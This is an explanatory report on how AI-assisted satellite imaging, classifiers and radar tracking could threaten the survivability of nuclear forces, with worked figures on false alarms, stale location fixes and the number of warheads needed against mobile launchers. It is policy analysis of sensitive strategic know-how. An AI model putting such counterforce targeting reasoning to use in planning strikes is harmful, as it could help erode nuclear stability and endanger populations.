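# AI and the Survivability of Nuclear Forces: Detection, Deception and Confidence in Retaliation

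## How nuclear forces survive, and what monitoring tries to learn

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to dissuade a rival from attacking by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat is credible only if enough nuclear weapons would still work after the rival struck first. A *second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. *Survivability* is the likelihood that a force, or enough of it, remains usable after an attack. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and most of them keep some on missile-carrying trucks or in submarines so that rivals cannot be sure where the weapons are. Better sensors, and software that analyzes their data, could erode that protection.

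Wohlstetter (1958) gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a RAND Corporation paper. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary under the same title, summarizes his argument as saying that a country can count only on the force it would have left after an attack, not on the force it has. In an invented example, one state has 1,000 warheads at a few unprotected bases and would keep 20 after an attack. Another has 200 warheads, half of them well hidden, and would keep 100. The second state has the stronger deterrent because more of its warheads would survive.

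Wohlstetter feared that this comparison was unfavorable to American forces. The Defense Post (2024) judges in hindsight that the balance was not so delicate, because from 1960 the United States deployed Minuteman missiles on land and Polaris missiles in submarines. This does little to undermine his reasoning, since the new missiles provided the survivability he had asked for.

"Usable" covers more than physical survival. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to undermine a second strike on the 80,000 Hours podcast: destroy the weapons, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences good enough to stop the remaining missiles. Finding hidden weapons matters for the first of these. *Counterforce* means targeting an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities or economy. A *disarming strike* is a first strike meant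 to leave the opponent unable to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation.

### Silos, bombers, launchers and submarines

The best public figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), which estimates every arsenal as of January 2026. All the numbers below are approximate.

| State | Land-based missile launchers | Nuclear-powered missile submarines | Aircraft with a nuclear role |
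|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 400, all in silos | 14 | 65 bombers, plus fighters |
| Russia | 324 long-range, in silos and on vehicles | 13 | 60 bombers, plus shorter-range aircraft |
| China | 775, in silos and on vehicles | 6 | 20 bombers |
| France | none | 4 | 50 fighters |
| United Kingdom | none | 4 | none at present |
| India | 88 | 3 | 48 |
| Pakistan | 126 | none | 36 |
| Israel | 50 | none (perhaps cruise missiles on diesel-electric boats) | 50 |
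| North Korea | number uncertain | none operational | none listed |

A silo is an underground shaft of reinforced concrete with a heavy lid. Anyone can buy satellite images that show where it is, so silo-based missiles rely on *hardening* and *numbers* rather than concealment. Hardening means that only a powerful explosion very close by will destroy the missile inside. Numbers help because an attacker has to hit each silo separately. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Lt. Gen. James Kowalski, as head of the US Air Force's nuclear command, described silo-based missiles as "vulnerable only to direct nuclear attack".

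As an illustration, suppose an attacker sends two warheads at each of the 400 American silos, and each warhead independently has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. A silo then survives with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so about 16 of the 400 would remain. The attack would use 800 warheads, compared with the roughly 1,800 strategic warheads that Russia deploys. Kadlec (2026), a US defence official, told Congress that land-based missiles set "an impossibly high bar" for a comprehensive attack. This claim makes most sense if it refers to the number of warheads an attacker would need, and is weaker if it refers to the number of missiles that would survive.

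The number of missiles an attacker needs also depends on how many warheads each one carries. Kristensen and Korda point out that one incoming missile with several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, which puts leaders under pressure to fire early. The third protection of a silo is therefore *readiness*, the ability to launch its missile before the silo is hit. *Launch on warning* means launching retaliation on sensor evidence of an attack, before warheads land. It saves the missiles but requires acting on evidence that might be wrong.

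Bombers depend on readiness even more, because aircraft parked on an airfield are easy to destroy. Crews can take off on warning, or commanders can spread the aircraft over more bases beforehand. In 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers, and during the year Russia moved significant numbers of these aircraft to three other airfields. Kristensen and Korda learned of the move from commercial satellite images, so dispersal gave an attacker more airfields to hit but did not hide the bombers.

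*Mobile launchers*, often called transporter erector launchers (TELs), are vehicles that carry, raise and fire a ballistic missile. They have little armour compared with a silo and survive by movement and concealment. A crew can park under netting, beneath a bridge or in a tunnel, and leave before anyone acts on a sighting. Russia and China rely on them heavily. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking on the same podcast as Lalwani, said the United States has none because Americans would not have tolerated nuclear missiles on their highways.

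A *missile submarine*, called an SSBN if nuclear-powered, survives almost entirely by hiding. According to Winter-Levy, it can hide because the ocean is enormous, seawater blocks radar, and modern boats are very quiet relative to the noisy ocean. It has this protection only after it leaves port. Britain has four missile submarines and keeps one at sea at all times, carrying about 40 warheads. In a surprise attack on a normal day, Britain's second-strike capability would therefore depend on that one boat. An American boat carries 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads each, so a single surviving boat could have 80 to 100 warheads.

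States mix these methods in very different proportions. About 70 per cent of the warheads on American ballistic missiles are at sea, compared with some 44 per cent of those on Russian ones. China has more long-range land-based launchers than either country, but Kristensen and Korda think it keeps nearly all of its 620 warheads in storage and has perhaps 34 deployed. Pakistan also stores its warheads apart from their launchers. An attacker might care as much about these two countries' storage sites, and the roads out of them, as about their missiles.

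### Four questions about one launcher

It helps to split "finding" a missile into four questions: is something there, what is it, where is it now, and can it be hit before it moves? Success at the first three is called *detection* (noticing that something of possible interest is present), *identification* (establishing what it is) and *tracking* (following the location of an identified object as it moves).

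This example follows a single launcher, with invented times and speeds. At 02:00 a satellite passes over a forest with *synthetic aperture radar* (SAR), an imaging radar that works at night and through cloud. The image shows a bright object, about 20 metres long, beside a logging track. An ordinary camera would have produced no image at that hour. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that darkness and cloud limit optical satellites to monitoring the ground for about 30 per cent of hours over land, on average.

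The object could be a launcher, a timber lorry or one of the support vehicles that travel with launchers. A sharper image may settle which it is, but not always. Fetter and Sankaran recount that in the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile that would have travelled in a vehicle that looked identical to a common semi-truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Even the best satellite image would not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of ordinary trucks.

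Suppose analysts do identify the launcher, at 02:20. The crew drove off at 02:05 at 40 kilometres an hour, so the vehicle may already be 10 kilometres away, and without another image nobody knows in which direction. If a commander orders a strike at once and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher will have been moving for 45 minutes by 02:50. It could then be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where the radar detected it, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. Roads and terrain shrink that area considerably, but even an observer who had tracked the launcher perfectly until 02:20 would need either a weapon that arrives sooner or one that can be retargeted in flight.

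Each type of force interrupts this sequence at a different point. An attacker largely knows where a silo is, so theMAIN remaining question is whether warheads can arrive before the missile is launched. (The attacker may not know whether the silo holds a missile. China has some 320 launchers for the silo version of its DF-31 missile, while the US Defense Department put the number of missiles loaded in the new silo fields at more than 100.) A submarine on patrol tries to avoid being detected at all. Mobile launchers are easier to detect and survive mostly by disrupting the later steps, so a report that some new system "detects" launchers is weak evidence that they are in danger.

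### Targeting, warning and verification

Governments watch each other's nuclear forces for more than one purpose, often with the same equipment. Fetter and Sankaran note that imaging, radar and electronic-intelligence satellites are used both to plan attacks and to monitor compliance with arms control agreements. Because these purposes have different requirements, a tool that is excellent for one can be useless for another.

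Surveillance for targeting has to answer all four questions, and the position it provides must be accurate enough to aim at and recent enough to still be correct when the weapon lands. A disarming strike requires this for nearly every weapon at about the same time. For example, if a system located 95 of 100 launchers, the other five could still fire.

*Warning* of a missile attack has to come within minutes. Infrared sensors in orbit detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile, and ground radars detect the warheads later in flight. According to a US Defense Department assessment that Kristensen and Korda cite, China's warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Operators don't need to know the exact launch point, but they must be right that the missile exists, because a *false alarm*,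 a report of a target where there is none, could start the war that the system is meant to deter. Russia and the United States therefore look for confirmation of an attack from two independent kinds of sensor before they authorise a launch.

*Verification* is the checking of a treaty, partly by *national technical means*, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. It can be done slowly, because a week-old picture of a garrison is still good evidence of whether a country has 300 launchers or 400, and inspectors can follow up doubtful cases where the treaty allows it. Missing a single launcher would not normally undermine an agreement, but it could cause a disarming strike to fail. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and its exchanges of official data ended too.

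The state being observed cannot reliably tell these uses apart. Pictures of its launchers that reassure a treaty monitor would also interest a targeting staff. Fetter and Sankaran think better warning or communication satellites generally strengthen deterrence, but they find the effect of better surveillance less clear for this reason.

### What AI adds to the sensors

Most of the artificial intelligence that matters for finding nuclear forces is fairly narrow. The central tool is the *classifier*, a program trained on examples to sort inputs such as images or sound recordings into categories.

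A classifier might, for example, separate launchers from other long vehicles in radar images. People first label thousands of small image patches "launcher" or "not a launcher". The classifier is essentially a very large formula with adjustable numbers, which turns each patch into a score between 0 and 1. During training, a second formula penalises wrong scores. A common penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the score that the classifier gave to the correct label. For illustration, if a real launcher gets a score of 0.3, the penalty is 1.20; at 0.8 it falls to 0.22. The training software changes all the adjustable numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Developers then test the classifier on labelled images that they held back from training.

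In use, a classifier gives unlabelled objects scores, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an analyst gets an alert. A lower threshold catches more launchers but produces more false alarms. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance that the object is a launcher, because that chance also depends on the *base rate*, the share of real targets among all the objects examined. The available labelled examples also limit what a classifier can learn. No training set contains a large number of real nuclear attacks, so a classifier for attack warning would have to learn from simulated ones, as the journal article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out.

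*Sensor fusion* combines data from several kinds of sensor into one estimate. A long vehicle on a radar image or a radio transmission from the same district proves little alone, but if software matches the two in time and place, they may justify a closer look. *Anomaly detection* works without examples of the target. It builds a statistical model of routine activity, such as the usual traffic at a missile garrison, and flags departures from it, which people must then interpret. *Large language models* can help analysts search, translate and summarise reports, and many now accept images too, but their summaries are no more reliable than the sightings they are based on.

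States mostly keep secret how much of this their nuclear command systems already use. Kristensen and Korda write that machine learning clearly contributes to many of these systems, and that observers assume its main role is support, such as maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring of nuclear forces, rather than targeting or launch decisions.

### Strategic stability and the people who run the forces

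*Strategic stability* is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first. War is still possible, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains that it would be a deliberate choice, not an attack launched merely because waiting looked too dangerous. Survivable forces support stability because a government that trusts its second strike can wait out an ambiguous alert. A government with doubts may not wait, especially if it suspects that its rival has noticed them. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, tried to model how such suspicions build on each other.

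The people within a government, though, have different information. The *nuclear operators* include political leaders, military commanders and crews. Political leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and mostly depend on others to tell them about the state of their forces. Commanders set alert levels and order launchers out of garrison or submarines out of port. Crews carry out those orders. A launcher crew knows where it is parked and a submarine crew knows how quietly it is running, but neither can be sure that no one is following.

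Warning officers see the sensor data before anyone else. In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported an American missile attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Oko used no machine learning. For an officer in Petrov's position whose system did use it, the danger would be *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output over better evidence or judgment.

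## Finding and identifying nuclear forces in images

Satellites photograph far more ground than analysts can examine, so AI is used mainly to pick out the small part that a person should look at. This has worked well for large, fixed sites since at least 2017. Vehicles are much harder to find because they are small, resemble other vehicles, and make up a tiny share of what the software examines.

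### An image search, step by step

Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, measured how far software could speed up a search along China's south-eastern coast. The sites they looked for hold anti-aircraft missiles, not nuclear ones. A typical site has a command post or radar surrounded by four to six launch pads, in a ring up to about 250 metres across.

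In the first step, *collection*, the team downloaded commercial colour images with a resolution of 1 metre, meaning each pixel covers one square metre of ground. They excluded about 5 per cent of the land, mostly thinly populated countryside, because the available images were too coarse. The remaining area was about 88,640 square kilometres, slightly smaller than Portugal.

*Tiling* means cutting the images into pieces that a classifier can handle. The software made about 66,000 tiles and moved a window 256 metres wide across each one in steps of 64 metres. The windows overlapped so that a site on the edge of one would be near the middle of another. This produced 19.7 million small images.

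The team used a neural network with about 100 layers for *scoring*. They had only 94 training images of Chinese sites outside the search area, so they flipped, rotated and shifted each one and added grey copies to produce 893,376 images. They also started with a network that had already learned general visual features from 1.2 million ordinary photographs, a technique called *transfer learning*.

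The team set the threshold at a score of 99 per cent, and 9,278 of the 19.7 million images passed it. Because the images overlapped, one site could trigger several alerts, so a second program grouped neighbouring alerts into 2,079 candidate locations and ranked them.

Four people with no experience of satellite imagery then reviewed the candidates one by one, pressing a key to accept or reject each. They took 42 minutes on average, or about 1.2 seconds per candidate. Three students with more experience searched the same area without the software and needed about 57 hours. Of the 16 real sites in the area, the novices found between 11 and 15, and the students found between 12 and 15. Both groups made very few false reports.

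Marcum and colleagues describe the assisted search as 81 times faster, but that figure counts only human labour. The computers also needed about 13 hours to score the images, after 15 hours of training. This computing time hardly matters for a concrete launch pad, but it would matter a great deal for a target that could drive away. It would be shorter today because chips have become much faster since 2017.

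Each step that removes false alarms can also remove real targets. No assisted reviewer found all 16 sites, because the software never displayed one of them. The network had given that site a score of 99.999 per cent, but only one window had triggered an alert, and the grouping program discarded isolated alerts as probable errors. One novice also rejected four real sites that the software had found.

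A military search would normally also confirm a detection with another sensor. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a radar satellite, which works in any weather, usually detects something unusual first, and an optical satellite then establishes whether it is a launcher, a supply vehicle or a decoy. The article includes no test data.

### Why rare targets produce so many false alarms

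Three measures describe how well a search works:

- *Recall* is the share of real targets that the search reports.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-targets that it wrongly reports.
- *Precision* is the share of its reports that are correct.

People often quote a single "accuracy" figure instead, which can hide a poor precision.

As an illustration, suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers among 10 million vehicle-sized objects, and a classifier has a recall of 95 per cent. It reports 95 launchers and misses five. The number of false reports depends on the false-positive rate:

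| False-positive rate | False reports | True reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | about 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | about 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 10 | 95 | 90% |

A classifier that is right about 99.9 per cent of ordinary vehicles is therefore wrong in more than 99 per cent of its reports. In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

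precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Here *b* is 1 in 100,000. Precision reaches about one half only when the false-positive rate is as low as the base rate.

Fetter and Sankaran are more pessimistic, estimating that a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent could produce about 100 false targets for every true one, compared with about ten in the table. Their ratio implies roughly a million other vehicles per launcher, ten times as many as in the illustration. Which figure is more realistic depends on how far an observer can narrow the search beforehand, for example to roads within a night's drive of known garrisons.

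A search with low precision can still be useful if people can check its results quickly. In the Chinese search, only 15 of the 2,079 candidates were real sites, a precision of 0.7 per cent before human review. Review raised it to about 95 per cent, because people could recognise a ring of launch pads at a glance. At the same 1.2 seconds per report, 20 analysts would get through the 10,095 reports in the first row of the table in about ten minutes. But a launcher and a heavy lorry may look alike to the analysts too, and then spending longer on the same image doesn't help.

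It is also hard to show that a classifier's false-positive rate is as low as one in a million. To be 95 per cent confident, developers would need to run the classifier on about three million representative non-targets without a single mistake. Marcum and colleagues tested their Chinese network on 376 images without missile sites and measured a rate of 1.6 per cent, or about six mistakes. In the real search, only 0.05 per cent of the images passed the threshold. The test images came from places 5 kilometres from real sites and may have been harder to classify than average. But an estimate off by a factor of 30 or more would ruin any calculation about launchers, and an enemy's countryside could just as easily be harder to classify than the test set.

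### Why looking again may not help

A natural response is to require alerts for the same vehicle in two separate images. If the errors are independent, the false-positive rate falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. Recall also falls, from 95 to about 90 per cent, so the search produces about 90 true reports and 10 false ones.

But errors are often not independent. Suppose that 2,000 of the original 10,000 false reports come from mobile cranes that the classifier always mistakes for launchers because they look similar from above. The second look removes nearly all of the other 8,000 reports, but neither it nor any further look removes the crane reports. After the second look, about 2,008 false reports remain, and precision is only about 4 per cent.

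If *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of two looks, the chance that both wrongly report the same object is

*f*² + *ρf*(1 − *f*).

With *f* = 0.001 and *ρ* = 0.2, this is about 0.0002, or 2,008 objects in 10 million, the same as in the crane example. Even a modest correlation makes the first term almost irrelevant.

The main reason to add a second kind of sensor is that an object that fools one may not fool the other. Radar responds to an object's shape and material, while a camera responds to reflected light. The benefit is smaller against a decoy designed to fool both. Whether or not the sensors differ, the observer must also be able to tell that two observations show the same vehicle, which is difficult if it has moved between them.

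### What satellites can supply

Fetter and Sankaran collected figures for commercial satellites in 2024. The last column applies their resolution figures to a launcher 20 metres long.

| Satellites | Sensor | Resolution | Coverage | Launcher's length in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet's Doves, more than 150 | camera | 4 m | whole Earth once a day | 5 pixels |
| Planet's SkySats, 21 | camera | 0.5 m | chosen places, about six times a day | 40 pixels |
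| Planned upgrade of the SkySats | camera | 0.3 m | chosen places, up to 30 times a day | 67 pixels |
| ICEYE, 18 | radar | up to 0.25 m | chosen places, day or night | 80 pixels |

Commercial operators have since launched more satellites, especially radar satellites, so these numbers are somewhat out of date. Government satellites may take sharper images, but their exact performance is secret.

No satellite in the table provides both sharp images and global coverage. In a Dove image, a launcher is about five pixels long and less than one pixel wide, which is too small to tell it from a lorry. A SkySat image may be sharp enough, but someone has to decide where to point the satellite. Radar satellites have a similar trade-off between coverage and resolution, because they scan wide areas at low resolution and produce their sharpest images by keeping the beam on one spot.

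Six evenly spaced visits a day would leave gaps of four hours, but a camera satellite can use only the visits in daylight and clear weather. Fetter and Sankaran checked hourly weather records from 2021 for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. All four were visible from above at the same time in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours. They conclude that even continuous coverage by cameras should not pose a significant threat to nuclear forces, and that persistent surveillance requires radar.

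Radar coverage used to be prohibitively expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites could image a given area at 1-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time, and that reaching 75 per cent would take 88 satellites, with each additional one costing about $1 billion. An ICEYE radar satellite costs $5 million to $10 million but covers far less ground per orbit. Fetter and Sankaran think that persistent coverage of the Earth would take hundreds or thousands of such satellites. Companies already operate communication constellations of that size.

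### How well current models do

The newest tests involve *vision-language models*, which take an image and a question and answer in words. They could help analysts because they need no special training for each new kind of target. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 of them on 10,738 optical satellite images of military sites in 24 countries, including launch sites, radar stations, ports and airfields. Most questions were multiple choice with four options, so guessing would get about 25 per cent of these right.

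The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 71 per cent. It did well at naming the type of site (88 per cent) but counted objects correctly only 59 per cent of the time. An observer needs to count launchers to notice that two have left a garrison.

The scores for drawing a box around a named object were even worse. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash scored zero. That zero is suspicious because Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall score, and a mismatch in the format of the coordinates could explain it. For each of the five proprietary models listed, the score for estimating areas is identical to the overall average, which looks like a clerical error. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also beat the much newer GPT-5.4 by 70 to 64 per cent. Given these oddities, the ranking deserves little weight, and the companies have since released stronger models.

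The broad finding that general-purpose models could usually identify the type of military site but were unreliable about the details is more believable. Lai and colleagues also asked about facilities that were not in the image. Gemini 3 Flash answered 87 per cent of these questions correctly, and Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model from China, 99 per cent. Those scores are decent for an assistant whose work an analyst will check. But if a model wrongly reported even 1 per cent of absent objects, a search of 10 million vehicles would produce 100,000 false reports. Every image in the benchmark also came from a military scene, so the average score does not measure how well a model would perform on millions of images of ordinary countryside.

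Unfamiliar viewing conditions can reduce performance much more than these averages suggest. Fetter and Sankaran recount a US Air Force experiment with a program trained to recognise a surface-to-surface missile from oblique sensor data. Testers then gave it data from a sensor viewing several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right 25 per cent of the time, but its own estimate was 90 per cent. The false confidence is worse than the low accuracy, because a commander who knew the true success rate would know to wait.

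Unfamiliar regions pose a similar problem. Marcum and colleagues also trained a network on a worldwide collection of about 2,200 missile sites. It reached 96.4 per cent accuracy, while the network trained on Chinese sites reached 98.2 per cent on such sites with less than a twentieth as many examples. They attribute the lower accuracy to the greater variety of sites worldwide, and suggest training separate networks for separate countries. A good result in one country is therefore weak evidence of how well a network will find nuclear forces in another.

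### Too few pictures of the real thing

Each network needs its own training images, and few images of real nuclear forces are public. Lai and colleagues note that most collections of military satellite images are proprietary or only partly open. The closest public equivalent to their benchmark has 300 images.

Training data is a bigger problem for radar than for optical imagery. The standard public collection of military vehicles in radar images, MSTAR, dates from 1995 and 1996, and researchers are still building on it, as in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026). It consists mostly of vehicles such as tanks and armoured personnel carriers. Radar images are also noisy and geometrically distorted, and an object's appearance changes with the angle of the beam, so a few pictures of a launcher do not show all the ways it could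 look.

Analysts disagree about how much this matters for real intelligence agencies. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argued that AI could not threaten nuclear forces because there were too few pictures of launchers compared with pictures of commercial trucks. In *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, Kallenborn (2019) replied that states collect their own images, by drone and other means, and keep them secret. He added that human analysts can check what the software finds and use their knowledge of military routine to narrow the search.

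Kallenborn is right that outsiders cannot judge secret collections. Fetter and Sankaran describe an American research effort to train software to find signs that North Korea or another adversary is preparing to launch a missile, and its developers presumably have more than public images. But most secret images are also likely to show launchers that were easy to photograph because they were on parade, in garrison or on exercise. A classifier trained on them could have excellent recall in tests and still miss a launcher hidden under netting in wartime.

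Software-generated images, called *synthetic images*, are a partial remedy. *Deep learning-based object detection of offshore platforms on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (2025) applies the method to a civilian target. The researchers had too few radar images of closely spaced offshore platforms, so they generated thousands of artificial scenes. They randomly varied the objects and their positions to keep the network from learning artificial patterns that real images lack.

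According to *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025), training on synthetic images has improved the recognition of ships in thermal images and aircraft in satellite images, but it can also make a model worse, so armed forces need skilled staff to decide when to use it. For hidden launchers, whoever generates the images must also assume what the launchers look like, and only images of real hidden launchers can show whether that assumption is right.

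### Silo fields, parked bombers and moving vehicles

The shortage matters much less for large fixed sites. Ninety-four examples were enough for Chinese air-defence sites because their layout is distinctive. The software could recognise a site with no missile visible, and the collection deliberately included inactive sites. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) extended this approach in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* by combining detections of a site's component objects, so that several weak clues in the right arrangement could together strengthen an identification.

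A launcher parked in a forest has no such layout. The sliding-window method suits targets hundreds of metres across, as *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks* (2018) points out, but does poorly with small ones. A window 32 metres wide, moved in steps of 8 metres, would produce about 1.26 billion images, 64 times as many as the Chinese search. Later detectors find objects of many sizes in a single pass, which solves most of the computing problem, but they still have to reject every lorry, barn and timber stack in the area.

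China's new silo fields were about as easy to find in images as a nuclear force can be. The silos stood about three kilometres apart in a regular grid across open desert, and the large dome-shaped shelters that hid the construction work also marked each silo. In 2021 Decker Eveleth, a researcher at the Middlebury Institute in California, found about 120 silos under construction near Yumen in Planet's commercial satellite images. Within weeks Korda and Kristensen announced a second field near Hami.

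Researchers made these discoveries by eye. Software stored the images and made them easy to browse, but the researchers decided where to look and recognised the pattern. A classifier might have found the silo fields sooner, but that would have made little difference to an attacker, because a silo takes many months to build and then stays where it is.

Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers on 1 June 2025 is a different case, because the targets could move but were standing still. Ukrainian agents used lorries to bring small drones close to several air bases deep inside Russia. The drones then flew the last few kilometres and hit aircraft parked in the open. According to the Ukrainian security service, human operators flew the drones over a remote link, and when a drone lost its signal, software took over, followed a planned route and set off the warhead at the chosen target. Some accounts go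 further and present the attack as a success for AI target recognition. The Ukrainians also reportedly trained the software on retired Soviet bombers in a museum, which would help with the shortage of training images. It is not publicly known how many hits depended on the software.

Even if the claim is entirely true, the software had an easy version of the problem. The planners already knew the air bases and the types of aircraft. A drone's camera a few metres from a 50-metre bomber does not have to pick it out from 10 million other objects, because nearly every candidate target on a bomber apron is a bomber.

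## Tracking mobile missile launchers

Once analysts have identified a launcher, an attacker still needs to know where it will be when the weapon lands, which may be half an hour later. Much of the public argument about mobile missiles is therefore about tracking, including whether anyone can track a whole force at once. The United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in the problem by 2020, according to *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), an article from the American Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI).

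### How fast a sighting goes stale

A *fix* is a confirmed position at a known time. If a launcher can drive at speed *v*, then after a time *t* it could be anywhere within a distance *vt* of its last fix. On open ground, where it could have gone in any direction, this is a circle with an area of

π(*vt*)².

Suppose a weapon destroys any launcher within a *lethal radius* *r*. It covers an area of π*r*², so the launcher's possible area is larger than the weapon's by a factor of

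π(*vt*)² / π*r*² = (*vt*/*r*)².

The table uses a speed of 50 kilometres an hour and a lethal radius of 4 kilometres, both chosen for illustration.

| Time since the last fix | Distance the launcher may have driven | Possible area | Ratio to one weapon's lethal area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.2 km | 55 km² | about 1 |
| 20 minutes | 16.7 km | 873 km² | about 17 |
| 30 minutes | 25 km | 1,963 km² | about 39 |
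| 60 minutes | 50 km | 7,854 km² | about 156 |

One weapon is nearly enough after five minutes, but the number needed rises quickly because doubling the delay quadruples the area. The number is also higher than the ratio, since circles can't cover a large area without overlapping. Even the most efficient pattern needs about 21 per cent more weapons, so the 30-minute case would take around 47, plus a few for the edges.

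Larger warheads give an attacker only limited help because the destructive radius of a nuclear explosion grows with the cube root of its yield, as Press explains in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023). To double the radius *r*, an attacker needs a warhead eight times as powerful.

For a force of 100 launchers, the ratio implies that an attacker would need at least 3,900 warheads if every location fix were 30 minutes old. That is more than twice the number of strategic warheads Russia deploys. If the fixes were five minutes old, the attacker would need a little over 100 warheads.

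### Roads, terrain and stops

Heavy launchers are rarely free to drive in every direction. If a launcher is on a single road with no junctions, it must be somewhere on a stretch 2*vt* long. Each weapon covers 2*r* of that stretch, so the attacker needs *vt*/*r* weapons. After 30 minutes, that is seven weapons instead of 39.

Junctions raise the number of weapons needed again. Suppose the launcher could have reached 150 kilometres of suitable road in those 30 minutes. Each weapon covers at most 8 kilometres of any one road, so covering the roads separately would take at least 19 weapons. In a dense network, one explosion covers parts of several roads, and the number needed approaches the number for the full circle. Steep or soft ground slows the launcher and so shrinks the area it could have reached, but it may also offer more places to hide.

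A crew that stops for half of the 30 minutes covers half the distance, which reduces the ratio from 39 to about 10. But the attacker benefits only if it knows about the stop. If the crew parks under netting immediately after the fix and stays there, the area the attacker has to consider keeps growing even though the launcher hasn't moved.

The attacker's knowledge is better described as a set of probabilities than as a circle. Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, an unsigned research plan with tentative findings, points out that a search which finds nothing is still informative, because it makes some routes less likely. For example, suppose a launcher is equally likely to be on road A, B or C, and a radar that detects 90 per cent of launchers searches road A without finding one. The probability that the launcher is on A falls from 33 per cent to

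(⅓ × 0.1) / (⅓ × 0.1 + ⅔) = about 5 per cent,

and the probability for each of the other roads rises to about 48 per cent. This knowledge goes stale as well, because the launcher may later turn onto road A.

The same proposal argues that much of the published debate has underestimated the difficulty of tracking launchers by considering only one sensor and one target. Some launchers will always be hidden when an attacker decides whether to strike, so the attacker would have to track the whole force for days or weeks beforehand.

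### Which delays software can shorten

The time *t* is the sum of several delays. Suppose a satellite takes 5 minutes to send its image to the ground, analysts take 20 minutes to find the launcher, commanders take 5 minutes to order a strike, and the missile flies for 20 minutes. The weapon then lands 50 minutes after the fix, and the ratio is about 109. If software does the analysts' work in one minute, the total falls to 31 minutes and the ratio to about 42.

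That is a large improvement, and analysis is a bottleneck. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher at the Middlebury Institute, told Inside Science that the volume of satellite data was huge, and questioned whether anyone could combine it reliably and deliver it in time. But in this example, even instantaneous analysis would leave 30 minutes and a ratio of 39. The saving also depends on commanders acting without a person first checking for false alarms.

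Software can also speed up *cueing*, which means using one sensor's detection to direct another to the same place. If the second sensor is on another satellite, however, software can't shorten the wait for that satellite to come over the horizon. Cueing also still needs a communication link, although a satellite that analyses its own images can send a short list of coordinates instead of a large file.

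The flight time would matter less if a missile could receive a new aim point after launch, as conventional weapons often can. Press writes that American nuclear delivery systems generally do not depend on outside signals, partly because an enemy could jam or falsify them and partly because a receiver would give hackers a way into the weapon. A state could accept those new vulnerabilities in order to hit moving launchers.

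### Following a moving vehicle from orbit

Radar can detect movement directly. *Ground moving target indication* (GMTI) uses the Doppler effect, the change in a signal's frequency when it reflects off something approaching or receding. The change is 2*u*/λ for a vehicle moving towards the radar at speed *u*, where λ is the radar's wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a launcher approaching at 50 kilometres an hour shifts the frequency by about 930 hertz.

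The satellite moves at about 7,500 metres per second, which can shift the frequency of echoes from the ground by up to 500,000 hertz. The software has to subtract this shift very precisely to detect the much smaller one caused by a moving vehicle. Because the radar beam has some width, echoes from different patches of ground are also shifted by slightly different amounts, and a slow vehicle may be lost among them. Fetter and Sankaran report that Canada's RADARSAT-2, launched in the 2000s, nevertheless detected passenger vehicles moving at only 8 kilometres an hour.

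A crew can break a radar track by stopping, because a parked launcher does not produce the motion signal that the radar follows. The radar must then switch to imaging, and high-resolution images cover only a small area.

Aircraft have tracked ground vehicles by radar since 1991, when the United States first used its JSTARS planes. They fly much closer to the ground than satellites do, so their radars need less power. But they can't fly over a rival's territory in peacetime, and air defences could shoot them down in war.

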